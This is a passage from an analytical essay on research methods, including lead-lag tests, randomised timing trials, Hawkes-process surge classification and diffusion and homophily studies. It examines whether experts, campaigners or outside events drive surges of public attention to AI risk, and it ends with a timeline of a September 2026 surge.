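The forecast is perfect, and the public's earlier searches can't replace it because they give no sign that a rise is coming. A Granger test would therefore identify experts as the leaders. That conclusion would be completely wrong, and more data would make the researcher more confident in it, to the point of near certainty after 30 releases.

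This is a realistic danger for AI. Bruinsma and colleagues cite an analysis that found English-language news coverage of generative AI spiked around major breakthroughs and policy debates. Experts comment on the same breakthroughs, often within hours.

The obvious remedy is to add releases to the equation, but in this example that wouldn't work. Experts comment after every release and never at any other time, so the two series contain the same information and no statistical method can separate them. Researchers need cases in which one happens without the other:

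| Case | Searches if only releases matter | Searches if only experts matter |
|---|---|---|
| Release followed by expert comments | rise | rise |
| Release without expert comments | rise | no change |
| Expert comments without a release | no change | rise |

Real data contain all three cases, but they don't occur at random. Experts are more likely to comment on a startling model than on a minor update, and the public is more likely to search for it. A yes-or-no variable for releases would miss that difference, so the estimate of experts' influence would be too high. Having people rate the importance of each release without seeing the search data would help. Even then, the list of events would also need to include leaks, accidents, lawsuits and films.

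Hourly data can show the order of events within a day. If an expert posts at 9 a.m., newspapers report the post at noon, and searches rise at 1 p.m., daily data put all three on the same date. A narrow window also leaves less time for another event to intervene. But hourly data can't rule out a common cause. If a release at 8 a.m. prompts experts to post at 9 a.m. and the public to search at 1 p.m., the experts will still appear to have prompted the public. Hourly searches also rise and fall with people's sleep, so researchers have to compare each hour with the same hour on other days.

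The best evidence comes from statements whose timing has nothing to do with the news, such as a lecture scheduled six months ahead or a book whose publication date was set a year ahead. If attention rises after many such dates, coincidence with model releases is unlikely to explain it. But organisers often advertise these events heavily, so the researcher may measure the effect of the advertising instead. Choosing the date at random removes the remaining doubts about timing.

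### Choosing the week with a coin

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, persuaded American news outlets to randomize the timing of certain stories. In each experiment, two to five outlets, mostly small, agreed on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and each wrote roughly one article. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on the subject. A coin toss determined which week the articles appeared, and the other week served as the comparison.

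Matching the weeks removed differences that the researchers could foresee, such as a presidential speech on immigration. Because a coin toss decided which week got the articles, a surprise such as a hurricane or a scandal was equally likely to fall in either week. It could still disturb one experiment, but over many experiments such surprises wouldn't favour either the weeks with the articles or the comparison weeks.

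The researchers ran 35 experiments and found that the articles increased the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area by 19.4%, or 4,442 posts, on the first day. The effect faded to about zero by the sixth day. Over the week, the articles led to 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's posts or 10.4% of a normal week's. The number of different people posting rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the increase didn't come only from the same people posting more. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles.

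This is strong evidence that news coverage leads to public discussion, which is one step in expert-led diffusion. About three extra articles in small outlets were enough to measurably affect a national conversation. But journalists chose the subjects, so the experiments don't show how easily an outside expert can get a warning into the news. The researchers also chose quiet weeks, when a story has less competition, and AI wasn't among the 11 policy areas. The effect disappeared within a week, so it is weak evidence about surges in attention that last for months.

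People can discuss an issue more without changing their minds about it. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity, each with 3,251 to 4,296 participants. They randomly varied whether people saw true or false news, and whether it appeared as ordinary news or sponsored content. What people read had a large effect on their factual beliefs but, in the short term, almost no effect on their political attitudes or the policies they supported.

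For AI risk, this suggests that people could learn from the news that experts are worried without coming to want a pause in AI development. Hoes and Gilardi did find that headlines about catastrophe raised concern, but only slightly. Also, most people already have opinions about crime and the economy, while many readers may be forming their first opinion about extinction from AI.

### Dutch news about ChatGPT

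A study of ChatGPT in the Netherlands found a similar difference between learning about something and changing one's view of it. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) examined whether news coverage had set off a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly negative debate about a supposed threat. They collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that Dutch news outlets published between January and October 2023, and surveyed the same people four times over those months, starting with 1,212 respondents and ending with 750.

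They linked the two by estimating how much coverage each person had probably seen:

exposure = log of the sum, over all outlets, of (days per week the person uses the outlet × its articles about ChatGPT in the four weeks before the survey)

Someone who visited a site daily when it had published 20 such articles, and read a newspaper twice a week when it had published 30, would score 5.3, the natural logarithm of 7 × 20 + 2 × 30.

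Comparing people with different exposure to news coverage in the same month removes much of the common cause that can distort a test based on national totals. When OpenAI released GPT-4, for example, everyone in the country lived through the same event, but some people saw much more coverage of it than others. Keen newspaper readers may also differ from other people in ways that affect the result, so Dubèl and colleagues adjusted for age, education, optimism about technology and several other characteristics.

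The share of respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% in the first of these surveys to 88% in the last. Among people who hadn't heard of it by one survey, those with more exposure were more likely to have heard of it by the next. The estimated probability was 45% for people with exposure one standard deviation below average and 54% for those one standard deviation above. But exposure had no detectable effect on how much people expected ChatGPT to affect society, or on whether they expected it to make society better or worse. The researchers found no sign of a moral panic, and the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT in the news fell over the period.

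The spring 2023 surge may have had more effect than this conclusion suggests. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (better), the average fell from 3.58 in January and February to 3.32 in March and April, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared. By September and October it had recovered to 3.59. The researchers reported a slight trend towards more positive views, but their statistical model needed each person's previous answer, so the changes it compared began with the spring drop. The trend was therefore measured from a low point and looked like an improvement, although the average ended almost exactly where it had started.

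The drop may have had nothing to do with the warnings. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the question. Their share grew from 56% to 73% between the two surveys, and the newcomers may have been more pessimistic. The exposure score is also rough, because it assumes that people kept the reading habits they reported at the start and saw a typical share of each outlet's articles. Errors like these tend to make real effects harder to detect. The study also covers ChatGPT in general, which many people associate more with homework and office work than with extinction.

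### Politicians, campaigners and climate change

Climate change is a useful comparison for AI risk because scientists raised the alarm and campaigners took it up. Brulle found in *Shifting public opinion on climate change* that from 2002 to 2010, Americans' concern about climate change depended mostly on the economy and on cues from elites. News coverage also mattered, but it largely depended on the same two factors. Giving the public more scientific information had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none.

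An extension of this analysis to 2013, using 74 surveys, again found an effect from elite cues but none from scientific information. It also found that advocacy by campaign groups had an effect. The scientists' reports seem to have moved the public less than the politicians and campaigners who used them, which counts against a simple choice between experts and movements. For AI, the equivalent would be a surge in attention that begins when Bernie Sanders or a protest group repeats a warning Hinton gave years before.

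The extended analysis also found that weather affected concern, contrary to the earlier result. Such a reversal is easy to get with only the later study's 52 quarterly observations. The researchers acknowledged that this was too few for robust conclusions about causes and that their full model was probably over-fitted, meaning that it had so many variables that it partly described noise. A quarterly series on concern about AI starting in early 2023 would have only about 16 observations by the end of 2026, even if pollsters had asked the same question every quarter, which they haven't.

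Elite cues can also push people in opposite directions. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, used nearly 200 polls to track climate scepticism in the United States. They argue that messages from leading Democrats made Republican voters more sceptical. A time series alone can't establish this, so they also showed party cues to 3,000 Americans in an experiment, which gave further evidence that the cues were a cause. If warnings about AI raised concern among liberals and lowered it among conservatives, the effects could cancel out in the national figures, and a Granger test on those figures would detect no effect. Researchers should therefore test the groups separately, especially since liberals and conservatives had already diverged in their concern about extinction by September 2026.

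### Attention during and after protests

Protests can quickly draw attention to a movement's ideas. Asercion (2022), in *How Black Lives Matter protests sparked interest, can lead to change*, describes a study of Black Lives Matter by Zackary Dunivin, Jelani Ince and colleagues. They tracked more than three dozen terms linked to the movement, including "systemic racism" and "prison abolition", in searches, news and social media. During protests, people searched for these terms up to 100 times as often as usual.

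The largest protests, in 2020, followed the murder of George Floyd, which could have caused both the marches and the searches. The choice of search terms helps separate the effect of the protests from that of the murder. Someone who had only heard about the murder would have good reason to search for Floyd's name, but much less reason to search for "prison abolition", an idea that comes from activists. The same method could help with AI risk. Searches for a campaign group's name or a slogan from its placards would suggest that the campaign had reached people, whereas searches for a new model's name are weak evidence of who drew their attention. The method is less useful for separating the influence of campaigners from that of experts, because groups like PauseAI take so much of their vocabulary from specialists.

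Searches for a term can rise a hundredfold with little lasting effect, particularly if few people normally search for it. In *The Effects of the 2020 BLM Protests on Racial Bias*, Primbs, Holland and colleagues (2024) found that measures of racial bias among white Americans dropped rapidly after the protests began, then slowly rose again as attention to the movement faded. They also drew diagrams of the possible causes to show which assumptions would justify attributing the drop to the protests. Studies of AI risk would benefit from similar diagrams, because readers could see at once whether a model release is among the causes.

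### A test for AI risk

Several studies of AI come close to a lead-lag test without running one. Neri and Cozman found only one turning point on Twitter, which can't show a regular pattern. Bruinsma and colleagues sorted 74 Swedish opinion pieces, too few for a daily series.

A better test is feasible with existing data. It would cover the 1,339 days from January 2023 to August 2026 and keep September 2026 aside, to check whether the resulting model can forecast a surge it hasn't seen. The researchers would need five series:

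- **Experts:** how many people on a fixed list publicly discuss extinction or loss of control each day. The list should include sceptics such as LeCun.
- **Campaigners:** protests, petitions and posts by groups such as PauseAI, with the date when a group announced each event as well as the date when it happened.
- **News:** the share of AI articles that mention extinction or loss of control, in a fixed set of outlets.
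- **Public:** views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI, and the number of different people who post about the subject and belong to none of the other groups.
- **Outside events:** model releases, accidents, lawsuits and films, each with a time and a rating of its importance.

The rule for choosing experts can change who appears to have moved first. Few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon before his post. If researchers added him to the list because the post became famous, they would guarantee that an expert came first. If they listed only people who were already well known, they would miss him, and the surge would seem to have come from the public. Selecting people by their jobs, such as everyone who has published research at a leading AI company, would avoid both errors.

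Different groups also act at different speeds. Daily data with seven lags suit news and social media, and hourly data would show the order of events in the three days around each large jump. Organising a march takes weeks, so a separate analysis should use weekly data with lags of up to four weeks. Otherwise the test would favour experts because they can post a warning faster than a movement can organise a march.

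Even a careful analysis of this kind would mostly describe quiet periods, because nearly all of the 1,339 days fall outside the spring 2023 surge. Experts could lead the small daily changes while something else starts the surges. Causes missing from the researchers' list of events could also still distort the results.

A randomised trial could address that second problem. Experts and campaigners would each prepare articles, talks or local events that weren't urgent. The researchers would choose blocks of three quiet weeks, with one week for the experts' material, one for the campaigners' and one for neither. Three weeks can come in six different orders, so the roll of a die could decide which to use. The number of blocks needed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect is roughly:

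blocks = (2.8 × typical difference between two weeks ÷ size of the effect)²

Suppose the difference in public attention between two quiet weeks has a standard deviation of 30%. Detecting an effect of 20% would then require 18 blocks, or about a year. Detecting an effect of 10%, close to what King and colleagues found for a week's posts, would require 71 blocks, or just over four years. Running the trial in several languages at once would shorten it, but doubling the number of languages would not halve the time, because big AI news crosses borders.

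These results would favour each explanation:

| Explanation | Daily, hourly and weekly data | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-led diffusion | expert statements come before news and public attention, including when there is no outside event | attention rises in the experts' weeks |
| Independent movement | campaigns come before news and public attention, and experts react later | attention rises in the campaigners' weeks |
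| Common cause | experts and campaigners stop predicting public attention once the equation includes outside events | attention rises in neither |
| Feedback | experts and the public each predict the other | attention rises in the experts' weeks, and then experts outside the trial speak up too |

The trial could show that experts or campaigners can raise attention in an ordinary week, but a few planned articles are very different from a resignation like Coxon's, whose timing nobody can randomise.

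## Reading the source of a surge from its shape and spread

Lead-lag tests need separate daily records of what experts, campaigners and the public did. Those records are patchy for older surges such as that of 2014–15, so it would help to be able to tell how a surge began from the curve of public attention alone. Some physicists have tried to do this by distinguishing two kinds of surge. An exogenous surge starts with a shock from outside the network under study, while an endogenous surge builds as people inside the network influence one another.

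### The self-exciting model

Searches for "tsunami" jumped after the Indian Ocean disaster of December 2004 and then slowly faded. Searches for "Harry Potter movie" rose gradually, starting well before a film in the series came out, and declined about as gradually afterwards. *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function of a social system* (Crane and Sornette, 2008) uses the tsunami as its example of an exogenous surge and the film as its example of an endogenous one.

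Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event can trigger further events. Seismologists use a version of it for aftershocks. For views of an online video, it gives:

rate of views at time t = V(t) + Σ μᵢ × φ(t − tᵢ)

V(t) is the rate of outside arrivals, such as people who read about the video in a newspaper. The sum covers everyone who has already watched it. Person i watched at time tᵢ and eventually leads μᵢ other people to watch. The function φ describes how long those people wait, and it follows a power law:

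φ(t) is proportional to 1 ÷ t^(1 + θ), with θ between 0 and 1

Most people who hear about a video watch it soon or not at all, but a few watch it weeks later. In the model, these late viewers make attention fade slowly.

The average of μ is the branching number, n, which is how many further views each view triggers directly. If n is 0.9, then 100 outside arrivals lead to 90 more views, those lead to 81, those to about 73, and so on. The total is:

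total views = outside arrivals ÷ (1 − n) = 100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000

With a branching number of 0.5 the total would be only 200, and with 0.99 it would be 10,000. The same newspaper story can therefore get little attention or set off a surge, depending on how ready people are to pass it on. When the branching number is 0.9, sharing accounts for 900 of the 1,000 views, but none of those 900 would have happened without the first 100 people, so it would be wrong to conclude that the public alone caused 90% of the surge.

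### Three classes of surge

The model produces three classes of surge, which differ in whether there was a large outside shock and whether the branching number is close to 1.

If there is a shock but few people pass the video on, almost everyone who watches is reacting directly to the shock, so the curve follows the waiting times and falls as 1 ÷ t^(1 + θ). Crane and Sornette call this class exogenous subcritical.

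If the branching number is close to 1, the same shock sets off a long chain. Each new viewer adds another delay, so a person who watches in the sixth week may be at the end of a dozen successive delays. Adding up all these generations gives the slower decline of the exogenous critical class, 1 ÷ t^(1 − θ).

The endogenous critical class has a branching number close to 1 but no large shock. Sornette and Helmstetter, in *Endogeneous Versus Exogeneous Shocks in Systems with Memory*, explain how a peak can arise anyway. Many small disturbances, each harmless alone, have effects that last long enough to pile up. If K(t) is what remains of one disturbance after t days, the average activity t days after such a peak is proportional to:

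∫ K(t + u) × K(u) du, for u from 0 to infinity

A disturbance u days before the peak counts in proportion to K(u), how much of it remained at the peak, multiplied by K(t + u), how much remains t days later. When K falls as 1 ÷ t^(1 − θ), the integral of this product over u falls as 1 ÷ t^(1 − 2θ). This decline is slower than K's because many of the disturbances behind the peak were already old, and under a power law old disturbances fade more slowly than fresh ones. Activity before the peak rises along the same curve in reverse. The formula works only if θ is below 0.5, since otherwise the integral is infinite.

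With little sharing and no shock, views just fluctuate and there is no surge to classify. The table gives the three classes that do surge, with exponents for θ = 0.4:

| Class | Exponent | Activity on day 10 compared with day 1 | Share of all views on the peak day | Build-up before the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous subcritical | 1 + θ = 1.4 | 4% | 80–100% | very little |
| Exogenous critical | 1 − θ = 0.6 | 25% | 20–80% | very little |
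| Endogenous critical | 1 − 2θ = 0.2 | 63% | up to 20% | long, and it mirrors the decline |

Crane and Sornette nicknamed the three kinds of video "junk", "quality" and "viral".

### The test on YouTube

Crane and Sornette tested the model on the daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% either got little attention or had views that fluctuated at random. The other 500,000 or so had bursts of views. They sorted these videos by the share of views on the peak day, using the cut-offs of 80% and 20%, and measured how fast each video's views declined. The most common exponents in the three groups were 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2.

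Sorting videos by peak-day share was bound to produce some of that pattern, because a video that gets nearly all its views in one day must also fade quickly. But the sorting doesn't guarantee that one value of θ, 0.4 ± 0.1, will fit all three exponents, so the fit is good evidence for the model.

As another test, Crane and Sornette compared how videos built up before their peaks. They grouped the videos by exponent, lined up the peaks and averaged the curves. Videos with exponents near 0.2 had grown much more before the peak than the others, as the model predicts. Comparing the labels with a list of videos that YouTube had featured on its site would have been a more direct test, but they don't report doing this.

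A build-up can also have causes other than word of mouth. A film studio announces the release date months ahead and advertises it heavily, so the Harry Potter searches may have come as much from advertising as from conversations between fans. Kiley, Dodds and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing the Shapes of Collective Attention using Social Media*, applied the method to words in 40 billion Twitter messages. They needed five shapes instead of three, partly to account for events that people expect, such as Christmas, for which attention builds up and then drops sharply. A government summit on AI safety could produce the same shape if its date is announced in advance.

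### Classifying one surge

In this invented example, an article about AI risk normally gets 200 views a day, and its views then surge as follows, peaking on day 0.

| Day | Views | Excess over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| −7 to −1, average | 200 | 0 |
| 0 | 3,400 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 4 | 548 | 348 |
| 8 | 430 | 230 |
| 16 | 352 | 152 |
| 32 | 300 | 100 |

A researcher would first subtract the baseline of 200, as with any measure of how attention fades. Attention does not build up in the week before the peak, which points to a shock.

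The next step is to measure the decline. The excess falls from 800 on day 1 to 100 on day 32, so the exponent is:

log(800 ÷ 100) ÷ log(32 ÷ 1) = 0.6

A proper estimate would use every day, but the days in between fit the same curve. The excess from day 0 to day 32 totals about 9,700 views, and the peak day accounts for 3,200 of them, or 33%. All three clues therefore indicate that the surge is exogenous critical, meaning that something outside set it off and people then passed it on.

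The exponent alone would not have been enough to identify the source of the surge, because an endogenous surge with θ = 0.2 also has an exponent of 0.6 (1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6). To tell from the decline whether a surge was endogenous or exogenous, a researcher would need to already know θ for Wikipedia readers.

The peak-day share has a different weakness, because it depends on when the researcher stops counting. If this surge kept fading at the same rate until day 200, the peak day's share would drop to 17%, below the cut-off for an endogenous surge, even though its origin would be the same. Crane and Sornette found that moving the cut-offs made little difference to their results, but they had hundreds of thousands of surges. For a single surge, the build-up before the peak is the most useful of the three clues.

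### How well the model fits

Mitchell and Cates (2009), in *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions*, checked how much the exponents would vary if the model were exactly right. They ran 700 simulations for each setting, each starting with an outside shock of 5,000 views. Averaged over all the runs, the exponents came out at the expected 0.6 and 1.4. The exponents of individual runs varied by chance, but far less than those of the YouTube videos. Some of the YouTube exponents implied values of θ outside the model's required range of 0 to 1.

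Mitchell and Cates ruled out the curve-fitting method as the main reason for the wide spread, since a better method gave similar results. Videos with few views probably contributed, because a handful of visits can change the tail of the curve. But random variation in the model couldn't explain the whole spread, so the model must leave out something important about how people find and share videos.

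The simulations also showed that surges with little sharing fade slowly at first, like surges with a lot of sharing, and fade faster only later. When the researchers fitted the whole curve, they got an exponent of about 1 for surges whose true exponent was 1.4. A journalist or researcher who classifies a surge after two weeks could easily conclude that the public was spreading the news when it wasn't.

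Sorting by peak-day share did better and, with a suitable cut-off, put every simulated surge in the right class. However, Mitchell and Cates simulated only exogenous surges, so they showed that the share can indicate how much people pass something on, but didn't test whether it can indicate that a surge came from outside. They recommended sorting the surges first and then averaging many of them to measure the exponents. That is good advice for YouTube, but there have been only three large surges of attention to AI risk, across a changing set of platforms.

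A subject's past surges don't establish whether its next one will be endogenous or exogenous. Oka, Hashimoto and Ikegami (2014), in *Self-Organization on Social Media*, studied the 3,000 most popular keywords in a sample of Japanese tweets over two years. They considered Crane and Sornette's peak-day cut-offs arbitrary and also used the size of each burst to classify it. Every noun had both endogenous and exogenous bursts, in different proportions. "Earthquake" was among the most exogenous words and "friend" among the most endogenous. If "AI risk" behaves like these words, an exogenous surge in one year is weak evidence that the next surge will be exogenous too.

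### What "exogenous" leaves open

Even a perfect classification wouldn't show whether experts or a movement had started a surge. "Exogenous" and "endogenous" describe how attention arrived, and either group can attract attention in either way:

| Who starts it | Exogenous surge | Endogenous surge |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | hundreds of researchers publish an open letter that leads the evening news | a few researchers' posts pass from follower to follower for weeks |
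| A movement | television shows protesters blocking a company's entrance | a petition spreads among friends and colleagues |
| Neither | an AI system causes a fatal accident | people trade screenshots of a chatbot's alarming replies |

Researchers' definitions mix these cases. Oka and colleagues count both earthquakes and appearances in the mass media as exogenous causes. *Classification of endogenous and exogenous bursts in collective emotions* (Wu, Sano and colleagues, 2022) includes news, government propaganda and extraordinary events. That study analysed 27.2 million comments about COVID-19 on the Chinese platform Weibo, using a self-exciting model, which predicts the time between comments from the pace of recent ones. The researchers called comments endogenous if their timing fit the model, apart from random variation, and exogenous if they were neither random nor endogenous. An exogenous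 burst in their data is therefore one that the model failed to explain, and its cause may be unknown.

The label also depends on what researchers count as the network. Suppose a professor posts on X that AI frightens her, and the post spreads. A researcher using data from X could correctly say the surge in attention came from inside the network, while one using Wikipedia page views could correctly say the same surge came from outside it.

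Several expert warnings in a row can also look endogenous. The overlapping warnings of spring 2023 could have made the combined attention curve rise gradually and fall slowly. Sornette and Helmstetter describe an endogenous peak as an accumulation of many smaller disturbances, and Kiley and colleagues similarly describe the Occupy movement as one large trend made up of small shocks. Weekly protests and weekly open letters might therefore produce the same curve.

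### Estimating influence from outside the network

Researchers who know who follows whom can learn more about the source of a surge than the shape of its curve alone can show. If a user posts a link that nobody she follows has posted, she must have found it somewhere else. If someone she follows has already posted it, she may have copied him, or they may both have read the same newspaper.

Assuming that users copied a link whenever one of their contacts posted it first exaggerates how much people copy one another. Suppose 5% of users have posted a link, all independently, and a typical user follows 10 people. The probability that at least one of those 10 has posted it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so many users who found the link on their own would seem to have got it from a friend. Myers, Zhu and Leskovec (2012), in *Information Diffusion and External Influence in Networks*, simulated this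 on the real Twitter network by picking users at random. Once they had picked 10% of users, about 30% of the picks falsely looked like the result of sharing.

Their model separates two kinds of exposure. An internal exposure happens when someone the user follows posts the link. An external exposure comes from television, newspapers or anywhere else outside the network. Each new exposure changes the probability that the user posts the link:

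probability after exposure number x = (ρ₁ ÷ ρ₂) × x × e^(1 − x ÷ ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ is the highest probability the curve reaches, and ρ₂ is the number of exposures at that peak. After that, people grow tired of the link. For news articles, ρ₁ averaged 0.13% and ρ₂ averaged 3.2 exposures, so even at the peak only about one exposure in 770 led to a post.

Myers and colleagues fitted the model to 18,186 links from a complete record of the 3 billion tweets posted in January 2011. On average, 71% of exposures came from inside the network and 29% from outside. For links about the shooting of the American congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords that month, the model detected a spike in outside influence within 10 hours of each of four developments in the story, although it had no information about the news.

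The outside share was 47% for politics, 21% for science and 18% for technology, though the politics figure came from only 25 links. AI risk belongs to all three subjects, so its share is hard to estimate from these averages.

In the model, outside sources reach every user with equal probability, which is doubtful for AI risk. Programmers who follow one another may also read the same newsletters. If a newsletter carries a warning in the morning and 50 of them post it by lunch, much of this will count as the programmers' influence on one another. Social media have also changed since 2011, and X now recommends posts from accounts that people don't follow. A post can therefore reach someone from inside the platform without passing along any of the ties in the model.

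A high outside share would not show that experts drove the surge either, because a newspaper interview with Hinton and a televised march both count as outside influence, just as both count as shocks in the Hawkes model.

### Broadcasts and chains

A post can reach 10,000 people because one celebrity shared it with all of them, or because each person passed it to a few others. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, measure the difference by drawing a tree of who got a post from whom and taking the average distance between every pair of people in it:

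structural virality = sum of the distances between all ordered pairs ÷ (n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of people, and distance is the number of steps between two people along the tree. If one person posts a warning and 100 followers repost it directly, any two followers are two steps apart, and the average distance between pairs is just under 2. If the same 101 people pass it along in a single line, the average is 34.

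Goel and colleagues traced about a billion cases in which someone introduced a news story, video, picture or petition to Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. Only 219,855, or about one in 4,000, reached at least 100 people. Even among those, long chains were unusual. Pictures and videos had a median structural virality below 3, even when people posted them 10,000 times or more. The median for news stories rose from about 3 for the smaller cases to somewhat less than 8 for the largest. For petitions, it was between 7 and 8 at every size.

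Size therefore depended mainly on the largest single broadcast. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports that broadcasts, not word of mouth, also dominate the very largest cascades on Weibo. If warnings about AI spread in the same way, a surge needs a person or outlet with a huge audience, such as Musk, a newspaper or a singer who supports a protest group. That favours the famous, but they needn't be experts on AI.

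Petitions spread most like a movement, since many ordinary people pass them on. Goel and colleagues suspect that this is because few large channels carry petitions. If so, long chains would reflect a lack of celebrity supporters as much as popular enthusiasm. A professor could also have started the chain. To learn anything about who drives attention, researchers would have to record who started each tree and who made its largest broadcasts, as well as its shape.

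The trees also give reason to doubt that the curve of a surge shows its source. Goel and colleagues sampled cases ranging from an almost pure broadcast to a many-branched tree with a structural virality of 34, and the growth curves of these two extremes had nearly the same shape. Those cases involved 100 to 1,000 people and lasted from hours to days, while Crane and Sornette studied declines that went on for months, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. But a smooth, gradual rise in posts about AI risk is weak evidence that people are persuading one another.

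### When one contact isn't enough

Someone can learn from a single post that Hinton is worried about AI. Going to a protest is a bigger step, and many people would hesitate until several friends were going. Researchers call something a simple contagion if one contact is enough to spread it, and a complex contagion if it takes several.

News spreads best through ties between distant groups, because each tie carries it to people who haven't heard it. A campaign spreads better within a close-knit group if people join only after two of their friends have. The first two members in such a group probably have a friend in common, who can then join and help persuade the next person. If the first two members live in different cities, they probably have no friend in common, so recruitment stops.

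Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested this with 1,528 people he recruited from health websites. He gave each person six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and randomly placed participants in one of two kinds of network. In the clustered networks, a person's buddies tended to be one another's buddies too, while in the random networks they mostly weren't. When a participant registered for a health forum, their buddies got an email inviting them to do the same.

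After three weeks, an average of 53.8% of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38.3% in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. He ran the comparison six times, and registration reached a larger share of the clustered network every time, according to *Spreading Behavior Online*, a page by his research group, the Network Dynamics Group. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after one, and a third email had a smaller additional effect.

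Attention to AI risk can surge while few people join a protest group, possibly because a broadcast reaches millions of people only once each, which is enough to make them curious but may not be enough to get them to march. A growing movement should instead produce clusters of new members from the same university, workplace or circle of friends. Such clusters among PauseAI's recruits would suggest that members were recruiting one another. If the recruits were spread evenly across the country and joined the day after a famous person's warning, the warning would be the more likely cause.

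Registering for a free forum is a much smaller commitment than going on a march, and Centola's participants were strangers. Real friends may be more persuasive, and one close friend might influence someone as much as three anonymous buddies. The experiment is still unusually good evidence about influence, because Centola assigned everyone's contacts at random.

### Influence or likeness

Outside experiments, people choose their own friends and tend to choose people like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. If two friends post about AI extinction a day apart, the first may have influenced the second, or they may have become friends because both tend to worry about technology.

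Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that observation alone can't in general separate contagion, where people influence their friends, from homophily, where similar people become friends. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey might have inspired him. But they might also have met through a club for thrill-seekers, or share a love of danger that nobody has recorded. Or the bridge might be collapsing, and both jumped to escape without either influencing the other. For AI risk, the equivalent of the collapsing bridge would be a frightening new model that both friends tried.

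The unrecorded trait causes the trouble. In this scheme, neither friend has any effect on the other:

Joey's earlier post ← Joey's trait → friendship ← Ian's trait → Ian's later post

Joey's post suggests that he is a worrier. Since worriers befriend worriers, it also suggests that his friend Ian is one, and so will post too. Controlling for Ian's earlier posts doesn't remove this link, because they are an imperfect measure of whether he is a worrier.

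An invented example shows how large the illusion can be. Half of all people are worriers, who post about AI risk in 20% of weeks, and the other half post in 2% of weeks. Nine in ten friendships are between people of the same type, and nobody influences anybody. A person has a 17% chance of posting in the week after a friend posts, compared with 10% in the week after a friend stays silent. A researcher who didn't know who the worriers were would conclude that one post by a friend makes people about 65% more likely to post.

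Earlier researchers had hoped to get around this by using one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than the reverse, while similarity should work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who had an unrecorded trait and no influence on one another. The supposed sign of influence still appeared in about 77% of the simulations, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

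Influence may still be real despite this result, and researchers could separate it from similarity between friends if they measured every trait that affects both friendship and posting. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) judges this to be generally out of reach because it takes very rich data. It also points out that friends tend to share surroundings. Two friends at the same AI company would hear the same rumours at lunch, however different their personalities were.

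Shalizi and Thomas suggest some partial remedies. One is to find the communities within a network and use them as a rough stand-in for the unrecorded traits. Another is to calculate the largest effect that likeness alone could produce and check whether the observed effect is larger. A third is to ignore friendships, split the users into two random halves, test whether one half's posts help to predict the other's, and repeat this with many different splits. This avoids the bias from studying friends, but it might fail to detect real influence. It would also be misleading for AI risk, because a new model would alarm people in both halves and make one half seem to influence the other.

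A social media company could get better evidence by randomly delaying some posts about AI risk for some of their readers. If those readers posted less about the subject during the delay than the other readers did, similarity between readers and the people whose posts they read couldn't explain the difference, because chance would have decided who saw the posts on time. Outside researchers can't run that experiment on X without the company's help.

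## The surge of September 2026

In September 2026, nearly every suspected cause of a surge in attention was present at once, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. An insider gave a warning, and senior colleagues confirmed it. Much of the public was already angry about data centres, and AI systems had caused several alarming incidents.

### From July to December

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a few of Anthropic's co-founders, but no chief executives, as DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*, pointed out on LessWrong. The letter set off no surge. Six weeks later, events moved much faster:

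- **7 September:** Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that the world is unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and says he expects developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- **8 September:** In the early hours, users of X discuss a mathematical result by an unreleased OpenAI model. That evening *The Wall Street Journal* publishes an exclusive story about Coxon's resignation, and 18 minutes later he posts a seven-part thread.
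- **9 September:** Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger and Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, have publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger adds that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who joins OpenAI's board the same day, expects people to lose control of a superintelligence for good if they build it without better alignment, as Axios reported.
- **10 September:** Senator Ted Cruz has called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister has proposed an international treaty on superintelligence, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.
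- **12–13 September:** Amodei publishes an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and tells CNN that he agrees with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".
- **16 September:** Charles (2026), in *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job*, reports that Bilal Chughtai has left Google DeepMind with a similar warning. Senator Chris Van Hollen wants mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams.

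Amodei and Coxon agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. The blogger paddo compared their texts in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Coxon thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

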